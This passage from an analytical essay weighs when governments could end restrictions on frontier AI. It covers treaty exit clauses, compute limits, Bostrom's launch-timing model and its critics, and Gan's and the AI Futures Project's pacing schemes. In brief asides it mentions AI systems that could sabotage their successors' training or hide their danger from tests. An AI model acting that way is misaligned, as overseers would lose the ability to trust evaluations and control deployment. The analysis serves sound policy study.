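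According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's board responded to North Korea's withdrawal by declaring the country in further non-compliance and telling the UN Security Council that the agency could not verify what had happened to the country's nuclear material. Many states still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI treaty would need a rule that a notice of withdrawal lapses if it is suspended. Otherwise, a state could serve almost the whole notice period, suspend its notice, and later leave almost immediately.

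A treaty can fail even if no state uses its exit clause. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation. A state that can cheat in secret may prefer to stay in the treaty, because leaving would alert everyone else.

### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation at the start. The organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. These conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

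The plan adapts the approach governments took to the ozone layer. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, they committed to research because they did not yet know which restrictions they needed, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster, so Finke would impose the restrictions immediately and postpone only setting the conditions for relaxing them. Governments could then see how safety research progressed under the limit before deciding how much progress to require.

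The treaty is vulnerable to deadlock. Extending it also requires consent, so a state that wanted the limit gone would only have to reject every set of conditions and then reject the extension. The treaty would then expire on a fixed date, even though Finke ranks accuracy first and a fixed time limit is among the least accurate conditions in the table. Finke doesn't specify whether the parties could extend the treaty a second time.

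A similar deadlock ended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) notes that the parties could extend it by up to five more. In 2021 they extended it by the full five years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Russia then offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump made no commitment. He wanted China in a new treaty, and China refused. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

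A senior American official said the next day that a further extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legal (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Those six months passed, and in late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed only to continue discussing nuclear risks.

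The AI treaty would also have more parties. If all 32 NATO members and China had to accept the conditions, and each independently had a 98 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all 33 agreed would be about 51 percent. NATO governments would probably coordinate, which would improve the odds. If unanimity looks too unlikely, Finke suggests letting a subset of signatories decide, but the United States and China would surely both insist on being included.

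Five years may be too short as well. START followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the If Anyone Builds It website. The Montreal Protocol took two years to negotiate, but its negotiators did not have to agree on what would make an unprecedented technology safe. Finke expects that American and Chinese AI experts, if surveyed today, would give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority.

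The NPT offers a better way to handle a deadlock. After 25 years, its parties had to decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Neither option ended the treaty, and in 1995 they chose to continue it indefinitely. An AI treaty could keep its current limit until the parties agreed to change it, while dissatisfied states kept the right to withdraw. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms. A limit that continues by default also still depends on states' willingness to comply. New START remained in force until 2026, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

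### Preparing for the expiry date

Companies could do much of their preparation while the treaty was still in force. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports times ranging from 1 to 3.6 years between the start of construction and one gigawatt of power capacity. A company could therefore wait until the second year of a five-year treaty, see whether negotiations were stalling, and still have a one-gigawatt data centre ready when the treaty expired. The investment would also give the company more reason to lobby against renewal.

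Governments could forbid such building, but Finke points out that each added restriction makes the agreement harder to enforce. Governments would at least have some warning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that further growth requires new data centres and more chip factories, and neither is easy to hide at that scale. If inspectors saw several companies building far more capacity than the treaty let them use for training, they could infer that the companies expected the treaty to end. They couldn't be certain, because companies also need chips to run existing models.

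### Why four months' notice

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. To stay ahead, the signatories need to be free to exceed the limit in time. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free to exceed the limit just as the other country finished building.

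Four months is unusually fast for a data centre. Finke is probably thinking of xAI's Colossus. The investment firm BOND reports that xAI built it in 122 days, but inside a former factory. For new buildings, Epoch AI assumes that 150 days usually pass between finishing the roof and starting operation. An outsider might also have an empty factory, but it would still need time to train a model afterwards, and the signatories would already have data centres. A six-month notice period might therefore protect the signatories just as well.

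A short notice period also makes it easy to leave for opportunistic reasons. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites the theory that exit clauses with long notice periods encourage states to join, since they can leave if circumstances change and need not fear that others will leave suddenly. Most of 86 international agreements require longer notice than Finke's four months, which would be at the 28th percentile.

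The calculation also depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes that reaching the limit would take roughly as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the far lower limit in MIRI's draft, an outsider would need so few chips that they could fit in an ordinary building. Construction times would then give the signatories almost no warning, so they would have to watch chip purchases instead.

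### Whether governments can lower the limit again

A limit on compute loosens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft, a developer using C operations can do after t years what would originally have taken C × 3ᵗ operations. The table shows effective compute after five years, as a multiple of the original limit, for yearly gains of threefold and 1.2-fold.

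| What happens to the limit | Algorithms improve threefold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 243 | 2.5 |
| It rises tenfold once | 2,430 | 25 |
| It doubles every year | 7,776 | 80 |

At the faster rate of algorithmic progress, governments could leave the limit unchanged for five years and still allow systems that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. They should therefore count algorithmic progress as part of every step, and sometimes lower the nominal limit to keep effective compute from rising.

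Raising the limit in small steps is safer only if people learn something between steps. Suppose models become dangerous at some unknown point between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If governments raise the limit straight to 10^27, the first dangerous model could have up to 1,000 times the compute at which models become dangerous. With tenfold steps, it would have at most ten times that amount, so it might be easier to contain. But if governments take all three steps without noticing the danger, the limit still reaches 10^27 and allows the same dangerous models.

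Suppose they do notice it and lower the limit. No developer may then start another training run of that size, but the models already trained under the higher limit still exist. Inspectors can require a developer to stop using a model kept at a monitored site and delete its parameters, but if the developer has published the parameters, copies may be on thousands of computers.

MIRI's draft has the same problem with models that predate the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't prevent people from using parameters that developers have already published. Their draft bans further training of such models beyond 10^23 FLOP, which would stop large modifications, but people could still use the models' original abilities.

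A stronger model can also help people build weaker ones that comply with the reduced limit. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers to transfer some of its abilities at much lower cost. The US government has already accused China of trying to extract capabilities from American systems. Better training methods discovered during the looser phase would also remain known, and data centres built then would still exist.

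Governments could make each increase easier to reverse by forbidding developers to publish models trained above the old limit during a trial period. Developers would have to keep these models at monitored sites, restrict access to their answers, and be ready to delete them if the limit came down. Finke's plan includes no such rule. The rule would hinder outside researchers, who could study the new models only with permission, and smaller companies, which could not build on them. The trial period would also have to last long enough for the dangers to show up, and thieves might copy a model in the meantime.

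## Declaring too early or too late: two models from 2026

Governments may be unable to undo the effects of lifting a restriction, so they must first decide how sure they need to be that the danger has passed. That depends on how much harm would come from lifting it too early and how much from lifting it too late.

### A rule for one more year

Let q be the chance that the danger persists. If it does, let r be the chance that lifting restrictions now, rather than in a year, causes a catastrophe that the extra year would have prevented. L is the loss from such a catastrophe, and c is the benefit people forgo by waiting. A government should lift the restrictions when

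q × r × L < c.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die of disease, ageing and other causes each day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose, as an extreme assumption, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, so a year's delay would result in 62 million more deaths. A catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. If r is 5 percent and q is 20 percent, lifting now would result in 82 million expected deaths, so waiting is better. If r stays the same but q is 10 percent, the expected deaths fall to 41 million, so lifting is better. The two options break even when q is about 15 percent.

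A 15 percent chance of persisting danger sounds far too high for an all-clear. The break-even point is that high because of the assumption about c. If advanced AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, it would be 1.5 percent. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a halt, so c should include only what more advanced models would add.

The probability r counts only the risk of catastrophe that another year of safety research would remove. Suppose lifting the restrictions while the danger persists has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a year of research would cut that to 45 percent. Then r is 5 percent. If research achieves nothing, r is zero and lifting the restrictions now is better than lifting them in a year, but the government should then ask whether to lift them at all.

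Looking only one year ahead can also mislead. A research programme might produce nothing for two years and then cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in the third. At the start, a government looking one year ahead would see no benefit from waiting. Over all three years, with q at 20 percent, waiting would save 328 million expected lives and lose 186 million. A government should therefore apply the rule to several possible delays, including one long enough for its most promising research to finish.

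Counting future generations changes the result far more than any of this. If L also includes 100 billion people who would otherwise be born later, the break-even value of q drops from 15 percent to about 1.1 percent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies an L of at least 10^16 lives and a break-even point of about 1 in 8 million, and no inspectorate could be that sure.

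### Bostrom's model

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and works out when they should want superintelligence.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now beats never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97 percent is worth taking. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

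Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can reduce the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The risk of a disastrous launch starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate s. The life expectancy of someone alive today, if the launch happens after t years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), whatever level it started from. The table gives the risk level at which to launch and the delays Bostrom calculates.

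| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, people launch at a 19 percent risk of extinction because waiting another year would not help them. Waiting would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about as many of the people who would have survived the launch would die of ordinary causes during that year. The slower the safety research, the more risk people should accept, which is the opposite of how most people think about an all-clear. This follows only because the calculation assumes that nobody cares what happens after their own death.

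The results also depend on assumptions about what people value. If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 8 months. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the best delay rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best delay is 1.1 years.

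People would also disagree about the date because some have less time left to live. If risk falls 10 percent a year, the same formula implies that someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch at 48 percent risk, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, would favour an earlier launch.

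### A pause just before the launch

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the future into phases. In Phase 1, nobody has built AGI, and researchers can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when an AGI system is ready but its developers hold it back. Researchers can then examine the real system. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months (2a), fast progress for about another year (2b), progress at roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years (2c), and then very slow progress (2d).

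Across a wide range of starting risks, the best policy in this version is to pause for some months or a few years at the beginning of Phase 2. In many cases it is also best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the productive part sooner, a combination Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also lets developers test the finished system. They first assume that seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, are equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Leaving aside any safety progress, a single pass would lower the average to about 20 percent, because the worst systems would almost certainly have failed. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk eight times in ten, so developers can hardly tell them apart after a few tests.

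With such tests, developers do better to decide in advance which results would lead them to launch than to set a launch date. This is the most useful part of the paper for anyone planning to declare the risk period over. But it assumes that dangerous systems will fail the tests rather than hide the danger, and the 2026 system cards give reason to doubt that.

### Objections to counting only the living

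Haggstrom, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects that most people have very different preferences. They care about their descendants and humanity, and few would accept a large chance of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

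In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one element of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out separately. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means readers should not take the delays in his tables as advice.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested a modest correction, in which people give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this correction would roughly double the wait, from 9.4 years to about 19.6, and reduce the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

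Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years would be roughly neutral. Averages don't show how gains and losses are distributed, and declaring the risk period over could raise a milder form of this problem if the benefits went mainly to those who could pay.

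Others pointed out that some possible outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and that superintelligence isn't the only route to longer lives. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If ordinary research halved the death rate, c in the simple rule would halve too.

### Four ways to pace a frontier company

Bostrom's choice between launching and waiting leaves out the many ways of slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four that the US government could impose.

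The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models. The second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be giving the results to its competitors.

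Under the third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. This would delay when an AI system could sabotage its successor's training. The fourth option is the cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Its assessors would have access similar to an employee's.

The AI Futures Project prefers the fourth option if governments can do it well, because companies would then slow down only when that made them safer. It also admits that a risk of 1 percent a month is enormous. That is about 14,000 times the rate American aviation rules allow, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Limits on computing power are cruder than risk assessments but harder to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

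All four have a deadline if the United States acts alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and suggests relaxing the risk limit if China accelerates. Relaxing it for that reason would not be evidence that the danger had passed.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk and a deadline on the delay. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard rate at any moment is

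λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k the step hazard per unit of progress, and v the speed of progress. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards. Because knowledge is a stock, anything learned today also protects against every later model.

The example uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, and the government allows a further 12 months of delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes catastrophe within a month 94 percent likely. The ceiling for the whole industry is 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.

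How long that takes depends on how productive the research is. In the main case, a laboratory that spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Spending all of it on safety removes hazard only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish. At that rate, one halving takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. This fits within the 30 months available, but if research were less than 0.57 times as productive, no policy could meet both promises.

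A workable plan needs more than the 17.2 months, which leave no computing power for building the next model. Gan proposes that the laboratory first spend up to a year on safety alone and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the original path needs only an eighth of it instead of half. The laboratory can put the rest into safety or give some of it to customers.

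| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | About 3.1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then a mix | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |
| A year of safety work, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% |

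(A productivity of 1 is the main case, and the 75 percent for full speed also assumes it. The 3.1 follows from Gan's formula.)

The 13 percent loss over five years understates how hard the second policy would be. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because the laboratory has much more computing power by the end. The model assumes that computing power keeps growing even while customers get nothing. A real company with no customers for that long would have trouble paying for the growth, and without it the plan would leave much less computing power for safety.

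None of these figures was measured. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures "for the sake of example". The figure for the productivity of safety research is based on the project's judgement that pacing would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan adds his own assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would produce that reduction. Nobody knows the true productivity, which determines whether the promises are possible at all.

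The analysis also assumes that the danger ends once the final model exists, but a government would need to establish that the danger had ended before declaring an all-clear. A monthly ceiling on the hazard gives only weak assurance, because a hazard that stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

The trade-off between the two promises holds despite these doubts. If a government keeps to a cap on risk and safety research is less productive than assumed, the delay grows and the all-clear tends to come too late. In Gan's example, development runs 25 months late if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. If the government instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, the dates stay the same but the risk grows, so the all-clear tends to be false.

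### Early or late

Bostrom wants the pause at the end, and the AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late, when stronger AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main case, the best time to pause is at the beginning. A 12-month pause then, with the research budget moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If only the usual 5 percent of the budget goes to safety, a short pause that starts after month 15.9 makes things worse.

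Part of the disagreement is about research. If safety work becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn early stops being useful, the best time to start a pause in Gan's model moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, from the 30 percent that an immediate pause would leave to 27 percent. Either change alone makes almost no difference.

The two models also differ on how dangerous it is to hold a finished system. Bostrom's developers keep theirs from general use, and in his basic model the only harm during the pause is ordinary deaths. In Gan's model, the most capable system is dangerous for every month it exists. OpenAI's 2026 incidents involved models it had not released, which favours Gan's assumption. A late pause is safe only if the developer can contain the system.

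Gan also finds that if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares for customers and safety raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every dangerous level. Under the same assumption, restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points. Slowing down can therefore be worse than doing nothing if the extra time doesn't improve safety.

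### What an overdue all-clear costs

In Bostrom's account, the largest harm from delay is the deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. Slow clinical trials do not reduce this harm much, because they would add the same wait for a cure whenever the restrictions ended. Delay would also mean lost economic growth. If more advanced AI added one percentage point to growth in a world economy of about $115 trillion, a year's delay would cost more than $1 trillion in the first year alone.

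Other risks are political. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, several of which get worse the longer it lasts. The apparatus that enforces it could push the world toward totalitarianism. A pause that governments presented as brief could become a permanent ban, particularly under a worldwide agreement, because no country could go ahead and show that the danger had passed. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. The worry about totalitarianism seems the strongest, because inspectors might need intrusive surveillance powers for decades.

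People may also stop believing warnings. Bostrom suggests that if a pause comes too early, the public may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later, necessary one. A commenter answered that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but seems unlikely for one in 2026. The commenter is probably right about starting a pause, but the problem could return late in a pause if officials kept calling the situation an emergency long after most experts had stopped agreeing.

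Rivals outside the restrictions also gain time. After about a year of an American halt, the leading developer might be Chinese, and American restrictions would then no longer govern the most dangerous models. A worldwide treaty would mostly avoid this but create another danger, because unused computing power would accumulate. At the growth rate in Gan's example, it would grow 16-fold in two years. The AI Futures Project warns that this stockpile could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved, so declaring the risk period over too late could make restarting development more dangerous than restarting it earlier.

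### Whether irreversibility justifies waiting

The usual argument for caution is that a government unsure whether the risk period is over should wait, because it can still give the all-clear next year but cannot take back one that led to extinction.

The argument is strong when the government will soon learn more about the danger. Suppose again that lifting restrictions while the danger persists has a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe. A test due within the year has an 80 percent chance of revealing the danger, and if it does, the restrictions will stay until researchers have fixed the problem. Waiting for the test would prevent four-fifths of the catastrophes, which raises r from 5 to 40 percent. Even on the extreme assumption that AI would prevent every death, the break-even value of q falls from 15 to about 2 percent, leaving aside the harm from any further delay. If no such test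 is expected, the permanence of extinction doesn't change the calculation, because L already includes it.

Governments can also keep their options open without keeping restrictions. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Under this approach, a government that declared the acute risk period over would lift limits but keep its inspectors. This protects against dangers that give some warning, but it would not help if the first sign of a mistake were a catastrophe.

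The argument's weakest point is its assumption that waiting is reversible. Deaths during the delay cannot be undone, and if a government used its emergency powers to make itself permanent, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. Engineered diseases or a nuclear war could also strike while the world waited for technology that might have prevented them.

Let w be the chance that waiting another year leads to an existential catastrophe that lifting the restrictions would have avoided. The government should then lift the restrictions when q × r × L is less than c + w × L. The table shows the break-even value of q when r is 5 percent.

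| Lives the government counts | If waiting is safe | If w is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today; AI would prevent every death | 15% | 17% |
| People alive today; AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| The living and 100 billion future people; AI would prevent every death | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 10^16 lives | 1 in 8 million | 2% |

The last row changes most. When the future is that large, the deaths during one year hardly matter, and the government need only compare two chances of losing everything, q × r and w. Concern for future generations therefore doesn't justify waiting for near-certainty, unless waiting is almost perfectly safe. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, makes the same comparison and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept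 even greater risks, and worries that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

Defenders of a halt can answer that w is smaller than it looks, because it includes only catastrophes that more advanced AI would prevent. Lifting restrictions would not prevent a war that starts before anyone has built that AI or agreed to use it. Nobody has measured w or r.

A government could also apply the rule every year and still wait too long. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Whoever is in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another decade of delay. To guard against this, the government could name the test or research result it is waiting for whenever it extends the restrictions. If the year passes without that result, its estimate of r was probably too high, and it should use a lower one next time.
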